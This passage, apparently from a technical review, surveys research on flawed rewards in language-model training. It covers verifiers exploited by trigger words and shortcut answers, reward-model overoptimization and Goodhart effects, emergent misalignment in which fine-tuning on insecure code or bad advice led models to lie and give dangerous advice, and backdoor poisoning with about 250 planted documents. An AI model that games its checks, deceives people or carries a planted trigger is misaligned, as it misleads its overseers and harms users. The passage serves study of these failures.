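Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models did worse, especially OLMo.

A likely reason is that a model that can only estimate the sum does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, where it has the most room for error. Suppose the correct answer is 80. If the verifier accepts anything from 72 to 88, the middle is 80, which is correct. If it accepts only 80 to 88, the middle is 84, so training pulls the model away from the correct answer.

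How reliably a trigger earns a reward also matters. In the main experiments, every output with the trigger earned a reward. The researchers then made this reward error occur only some of the time.

| Trigger | Fires 80% of the time | Fires 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" or an approximate answer | better than the original plateau | better still |
| "python" | long delay, but no complete collapse | close to ideal, with a slight delay |

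With the "python" error at 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse. It started recovering after about 100 steps but stayed below the level of clean training. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error.

Average rewards explain part of this. If the trigger works 80% of the time, a wrong answer containing it earns 0.8 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1. Training therefore favours real solutions once the model can produce them reliably. But even a trigger that works 50% of the time would at first earn more than real attempts, because the untrained models are only about 20% accurate. The models must have learned arithmetic before the trigger could spread through their answers, which might not happen on a harder task.

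### Verifiers with natural flaws

Researchers have found the same range of outcomes with verifiers whose flaws were unintentional. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that require a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule.

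The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with this verifier and one with a stricter verifier that renamed the trains before checking, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. With the original verifier, a gap between the reward and the stricter score appeared midway through training and kept widening, while with the stricter verifier it stayed near zero. When the researchers tested existing models, they counted 40 such lists in the ten easiest levels of the puzzle set and 458 in the ten hardest, presumably because real rules were harder to find there.

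A verifier can also become easier to exploit as its measured accuracy improves. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model that reconsidered rejected answers. On a fixed test set, it then recognized 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy began producing near-empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. Its reward rose sharply while its accuracy collapsed. Even the best version saved during training scored only 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the policy was trained with the verifier that had not been fine-tuned.

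That original verifier was also easy to fool when the researchers tested it with misleading answers. The policy never learned to exploit this, perhaps because the model was not capable enough. A different type of verifier, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, resisted nearly all of these attacks. When they trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference judgment throughout.

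In a third case, the flaw inflated the reward but did little harm to accuracy on new tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) in some runs and about a hundred stricter tests per task in others. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward. On new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points more accurate, and Zhang ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

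Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests rewarded but that failed the stricter tests, and found that about half were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow, even in runs twice as long. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and 55 wrong programs from the largest group were all different. The bugs were ordinary and probably had no simple common feature for the model to learn. Zhang found similar results in two other small models and makes no claim about larger ones.

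Sampling from the model before training was enough to predict where bad rewards would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per task and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of bad rewards during training. This check can find errors that a model already makes, but not tricks it learns later.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The three natural cases fit that conclusion. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

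### What it takes to guarantee a good result

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that an agent cannot work out from experience which rewards are false without some assumption about where the errors are. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot cannot rule out that the shower reading is right and the reading for baking cakes is wrong.

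Suppose baking is worth 1 per hour and showering is worth 0 in one world, and the values are reversed in another. The sensor readings are the same in both, so the robot behaves the same way. If it spends 70% of its time baking and the rest showering, it earns 0.7 per hour in one world and 0.3 in the other. However it divides its time, the two figures add up to 1, so in at least one world it misses at least half the reward it could have earned. This is the argument about the two banks, with rewards in place of labels. The general theorem is that if any observed reward could come from any true reward, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

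An agent can do badly even when it knows that reward errors are rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where, for example, at most two of 100 possible situations give a false reward. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can still lose 99% of what it could have earned, because the situation that looks best may be one with a false reward. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true rewards can do just as badly.

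Moya and colleagues prove a related limit for language models. If all the information comes from the verifier, the training record looks the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. So no method that uses only this record can detect accepted errors, or be guaranteed to reduce them without also losing correct outputs. A person who reads the outputs can do better, but only by using knowledge of the task that the verifier did not supply.

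A guarantee is possible when the agent can learn the value of a situation without being in it. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. Suppose false readings can occur in at most q situations. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q different situations. With q = 2, observations from five different situations are enough, because at least three must be right. This method works for faulty sensors, where the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. It wouldn't correct a bias that all the evaluators share, such as a preference for longer answers.

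For language models, the outside information can come from checking a sample of accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues tested this on a task in which a small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and trained the model to avoid the errors they found, 95.2% of its answers were correct. This result is encouraging, but their theorem requires the checks to cover every kind of accepted error that the model produces, and checking a quarter of the answers is not guaranteed to do that.

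Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten overcame most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau. With the trigger "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while one step in two prevented it. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed verifier then gave every output the same reward, and the models learned from the perfect one.

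When no better feedback is available, an agent can limit its losses by optimizing less. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses at random among the situations whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of situations give false rewards and high true rewards are common, the agent's average loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward.

One experiment used a grid with one false tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and four good tiles worth 0.9 each. A standard learning algorithm settled on the false tile and earned a true reward of 0.01 per step. An agent that chose at random among the tiles showing at least 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the random agent earned 0.05, so choosing at random depends on good options being much more common than false ones.

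## How stronger optimization lowers the tolerable error

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to improve a model's output. It draws n outputs and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This also selects for errors, because an output can score highest by being good or by being overrated. The selected outputs are therefore overrated on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero across all outputs.

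### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Let V be an output's true value and X the error in its score, so that the proxy score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². For any number k, the covariance of V − kU with U is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero when k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − kU then averages zero whatever the score. The expected true value of an output that scores u is therefore

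E[V | U = u] = u × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. The table applies this to scores that are the sum of a true value and an error, each with variance 1, so on average half of any score is error.

| Outputs sampled | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | True value if scores were perfect |
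|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting by the noisy score still helps here, but it takes many more outputs. Matching a perfect judge's choice from 10 outputs takes just over 40, and matching its choice from 1,000 takes about 250,000. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the top-scoring output of 1,000 has an average true value of only 1.03.

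In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the same formula and point out that true value always rises with the proxy score under these assumptions. Independent normal error can still slow the improvement.

### When very large errors are not rare enough

That reassurance depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

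Suppose instead that the errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of an error above x. The largest error is then about 10 among 1,000 outputs and about 100 among a million. True values are still normally distributed, so the best one rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. With a million outputs, the selected output is usually the one with the largest error, and its true value is about average. The errors are still independent of quality, but selecting harder now loses the earlier gains.

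Developers usually try to limit such damage with the KL penalty, so training maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when this penalty protects the true value.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty raises the average true value. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each output's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Because the reward U is the true value V plus the error X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², the e^(V/β) factor raises its average to σ²/β. With σ² = 1, that average is 1 when β is 1 and 10 when β is 0.1. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true value has no upper limit, its average rises without limit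 as the penalty weakens.

With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail completely. In the 1/x³ example, the base model makes errors above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model gains more than 10 points of proxy reward on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A policy that produces errors above a million in one output in 100,000 gets a similar gain at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With normal errors of variance 1, raising the average error by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

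The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the true value stays at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how it is done. A reward with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail verdict, prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but a policy can still exploit such a reward, as the trigger-word experiments showed.

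Whether optimization helps also depends on how heavy the true value's tail is relative to the error's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization is useful while the true value has the heavier tail, then becomes useless and finally harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

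They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward at a divergence of 13 nats, so the sequence would be a very poor way to exploit Starling.

This is good evidence that these two models did not have the catastrophic flaw in the range the researchers could search. It is weaker evidence about errors, because they measured the reward, not the gap between reward and true value. They also could not search every possible sequence, since there are more than 10^2000, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and clipping them would teach a trading agent to ignore huge losses.

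Light-tailed error is not sufficient either, because the proof also needs the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value is standard normal and the score is exact, except that outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from one of these outputs than from one whose true value is above 6, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops finding better outputs.

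*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors are more likely on low-value outputs. Optimization then drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error distribution has a lighter tail. Knowing the shape of this distribution is therefore of limited use without knowing which outputs have the large errors.

### The rise and fall of true reward

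In the best-known measurements, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. In each pair of outputs, the one it scored higher was always labeled as better, so the labels contained no random flips. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized GPT-3 policies against those models.

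The true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty above. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of outputs. The next table uses made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

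| Outputs sampled | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 outputs. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

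One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the true reward. Single questions do not follow the curve exactly, however, and the best of 30,000 answers had a positive true score again.

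The formula for independent normal error cannot produce this fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to outputs unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the model may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that outputs with large errors tend to have low true value.

The synthetic judge made these measurements affordable, but it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. The experiments give little evidence about how a more capable policy would behave, because they compared only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

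### Later findings on over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. Penalizing long answers did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

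The pattern also appears when a judge scores answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached a true score of 31.2% on a different set of questions after about 240 steps. The true score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than it had been at about step 240. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

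*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other curves that an imperfect proxy can produce, including steady improvement and immediate decline. An error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Collecting more data raises the amount of optimization a reward model can withstand, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy with a KL divergence of at most K. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that

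gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given output is a candidate answer to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the bound. Doubling the useful amount of optimization then requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million if p is 1.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 outputs. The peak true reward grew in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. The same relationship held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. However, these flips were random, and the judge was again a reward model rather than a person.

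Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh outputs as the policy changes. If α and β stay the same and the stages are not too short, dividing a run of total length d into k stages adds βd log k to the final true reward under Gao and colleagues' formula. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four.

### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs from the current policy or the base model, but this test can miss large errors that are rare in those outputs. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are worth 0.9 and nearly all the others are worth 0.2, and a reward model scores all of these exactly right. The remaining programs, one in 10,000, are fakes that are worth 0 but get a score of 1.

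The average squared error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 programs has a 90% chance of containing no fakes. The table shows what happens when developers use this reward model to select programs.

| Programs sampled | Chance that a fake wins | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
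| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Regret is the best achievable true value, here 0.9, minus the true value a policy achieves. A policy that fully optimized this reward would produce only fakes, so its regret would be 0.9, the largest possible. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which the score is positively correlated with quality across the model's usual outputs, but the worst output, which has a probability of 2%, gets the highest score.

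Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. If ε² is the average squared error on the base model's outputs, then, apart from constants, the regret of best-of-n is at most a term that shrinks as n grows plus

√(n × ε²).

Choosing from n outputs can make a rare output up to n times as likely, which is why n multiplies the error. In the example, the second term is 0.1 for 100 programs and 1 for 10,000, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. Developers who sample ten times as many outputs need an average squared error ten times smaller to keep this term constant. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the actual regret grows at about this rate.

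They found the same risk in practice when they used best-of-n with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Selecting from 8,192 answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. A more cautious selection method, which limits how much rare outputs can gain from high scores, turned the smaller reward model's loss into a 0.9% gain, though this was within the margin of error.

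Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the strongest possible optimizer, an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for that policy to be safe. The bound is inversely proportional to the chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome, so it is large when the designers can't predict which outcomes will be possible.

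Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, and the chance of attaining any given outcome is at most one in a million. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is only about 290 kilobytes. This requirement is a serious obstacle only if safe outcomes are much rarer or particular outcomes much harder to attain, as Marklund and colleagues expect in complex environments. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They extend it to groups of outcomes with the same value, but not to more realistic kinds of generalization.

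They also prove that a rough proxy can be useful when optimization is limited. Some combination of proxy and optimization level does better than no optimization, however little information designers can supply, provided that some starting policies are better than others. The same proxy can therefore be helpful at one level of optimization and catastrophic at another.

### Errors that barely matter and errors that help

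Best-of-n can pick a rare output the first time it appears. Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, change probabilities gradually. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which errors matter during that process. In their simplest case, every output has its own adjustable score, and raising it makes the output more probable. The score changes at a rate of

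(probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward).

An overrated output with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore gains probability very slowly at first. If its reward is below average even with the error, it generally does not gain any.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on certain outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T if the initial probability of those outputs is at most

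2δ / (D × e^(10B²T)).

δ is the permitted difference between the two policies (their total variation distance), D is the largest reward error, and B is the length of the longest vector that represents an output. Time corresponds roughly to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. With δ = 0.01, D = 1 and B = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Training time T | Largest initial probability covered |
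|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | about 1 in a million |
| 2 | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 5 | about 4 in 10^24 |

Each additional unit of training time divides the error limit by about 22,000. Errors above the limit may still be harmless, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem guarantees nothing for indefinite training unless the initial probability is zero. It also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network.

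Some errors can even speed up learning, by lowering the reward of a mediocre output that training would otherwise favor over the best one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the many remaining outputs have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, while the best output's score rises at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The mediocre output gains so much faster that the best one becomes less probable. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the rare best output has little influence on training.

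If the proxy wrongly assigns a reward of −1 to the mediocre output, only the best output scores above average, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start. Similarity between outputs can change the result, because learning to produce a mediocre output may also make a similar, better one more likely.

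To test the idea, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both ways of scoring tended to work well. In some exceptions to this pattern, partial credit taught both instructions when all-or-nothing credit failed.

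Shang and colleagues also used the theory to judge reward models. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that leaves out some mistakes unlikely to affect training. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would raise the true reward most. But its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so counting errors more carefully still did not reliably predict how much harm they would do.

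## When a small share of bad examples changes behaviour broadly

A wrong answer key or a verifier with a loophole mostly harms performance on its own task, but bad training examples on one subject can also change a language model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

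They also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount the original explanation that an innocent request gives the assistant a reason to write the code without malice.

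Every answer in the original dataset was bad. Developers are more likely to have a few bad examples among many good ones, so it matters how the effect changes with the share or number of bad examples.

### How large a share it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000 examples, all answering the same kind of request. A strict grader then checked the model's replies to 44 unrelated prompts for malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice in its training data was subtly wrong, but when it was trained on code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure.

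Wang and colleagues also analysed the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks it into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

Behavioural tests can also detect an effect with 5% bad examples, if the prompts resemble those examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o's rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were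 31.2% and 43.3%.

The standard questions probably revealed less here than in OpenAI's tests because the good examples were chats and the bad ones were code. A model can fit such a mixture by misbehaving only when code is involved. In OpenAI's mixtures, good and bad answers followed similar requests, so the model had no such cue.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how specific the cue can be. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

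In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty and found effects at even lower shares of bad data. They added wrong medical answers to a standard instruction-following dataset and tested whether models fine-tuned on it would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than before fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B's was only 8% lower. A second test, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, gave less regular results.

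| Share of bad data | Deception rate, Llama | Deception rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | |
| 50% | 26.7% | |

Hu and colleagues conclude that clear deception begins at about 30% bad examples for Llama and 2% for Qwen. The Llama figure depends on a single high value, since the deception rate falls again at 50%. Qwen's rate rises steadily, but at 2% it is only about one point above its level before any fine-tuning, 21.7%.

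These results don't support a single threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate depends on the judge and its cut-off score as well as the model and the data. Many models hardly show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Training length matters too, because models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the broad misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance.

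### How much good data reverses the change

Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on good examples in batches of four. After 35 steps, secure code had reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how general this quick recovery is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and the model recovered within 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. At least in this model, the number of safe examples was a poor guide to how much they had corrected its behaviour.

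Recovery can also be incomplete. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 helpful chat examples, which brought its rate of misaligned answers to standard questions close to zero. With the Python-string instruction, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The extra training had removed nearly all of the effect, but the original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer in this test.

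Correcting bad examples seems to work better than removing them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones reduced misalignment more than deleting them. In a separate test on a model that was already misaligned, corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the questions in the bad data. This suggests that the corrections counteract a general tendency instead of overwriting individual answers.

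### Planted documents and the trouble with percentages

When somebody plants bad data on purpose, the number of bad examples can matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied documents that teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. About 250 documents were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents fell from 0.0035% of the training data to 0.00016%. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to how well a given number of bad examples worked.

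Suppose a developer allows planted text to make up as much as 0.001% of the training data. For the smallest model, that limit would allow about 70 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest, it would allow about 1,500, six times as many as needed. The same percentage limit can therefore be safe for a small model and unsafe for a larger one.

The effect of bad examples depends on their share among inputs that the model treats as similar. Clean text makes the planted documents a smaller share of the dataset but doesn't contradict them, because it doesn't contain the trigger. Nearly every text with the trigger is a planted one, however large the dataset is. The bank clerk's misread upstrokes were also a small share of all the labels but a majority of those on one kind of image.

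The figure of 250 has not been shown to hold generally either. Souly and colleagues tested a few simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. In one setting, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether planted behaviour survives the full training of a commercial model.

It is less clear whether the number or the share of bad examples matters more for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues kept the size of their dataset fixed, so 25% bad data always meant 1,500 bad examples, and their results cannot separate the two. Both measures may also be too crude, because they count all bad examples equally. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced the effect to individual training examples and found that some had much more influence than others, so it concluded that sorting them into benign and malign is too simple.

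A few examples in a prompt can change a model's answers even without training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), two bad demonstrations about finance led to misaligned answers 40.6% of the time, but with 64 demonstrations the rate was only 7.8%. The test used a single set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt could explain the decline.

### Errors that agree and errors that cancel

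Digit classifiers can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, yet 5% bad examples can affect a language model. These results are compatible if the bad examples push the model in the same direction.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 5% of them bad, and each bad example pushes the model by one unit. If the 500 pushes point in unrelated directions, most of them cancel, and their total is typically about √500, or 22 units. If they all point the same way, the total is 500. With ten times as much data and the same 5% share, the totals are about 71 and 5,000. The random total falls from 0.22% to 0.07% of the dataset's size, while the consistent total stays at 5%. Real pushes change as the model learns, but this is the basic reason more data helps with random errors and not with consistent ones.

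A network has to memorize random wrong labels one at a time, but thousands of insecure programs could all have the same explanation, that the assistant doesn't mind harming the user. A change that makes the model behave more like such an assistant makes all of those programs more probable at once, and it also affects the model's answers about medicine or history.

Krestnikov used a 3.08-billion-parameter model to repeat the comparison of random and consistent errors in mathematics. The table adds a third condition, in which one visible digit of the problem determines which wrong solution appears. As with the smaller models, 50% means no preference for the truth.

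| How the wrong solutions arise | Probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 56.6% |
| From one consistent false rule | 49.3% |
| From a choice that a visible digit determines | 43.7% |

Models favoured the truth only when they could not predict the error. Smaller models gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability when random errors outnumbered it four to one, well above its 20% share of the text. When a consistent false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. The third result is harder to interpret than these two, because a model that is less sure of its arithmetic would also score below 50%.

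These experiments concern arithmetic, but studies of emergent misalignment itself also provide evidence. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read fine-tuning datasets and rate how coherently each one pushed towards a given kind of misbehaviour, rather than containing scattered noise. Each dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that increased after training. Some of the datasets were harmless, so part of this correlation may reflect the difference between flawed and sound data.

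Researchers have also produced the broad change without any bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes taking a small set of directions already present in the model and adding them to its internal activity. As the researchers added them more strongly, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing these directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they are not the whole mechanism.

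A model may adopt a broad change, even when a narrow one would fit the data, because the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower training loss. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence for this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules on risky financial advice. None fitted the data equally well while leaving the model's general behaviour clearly better.

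### What the common explanation leaves open

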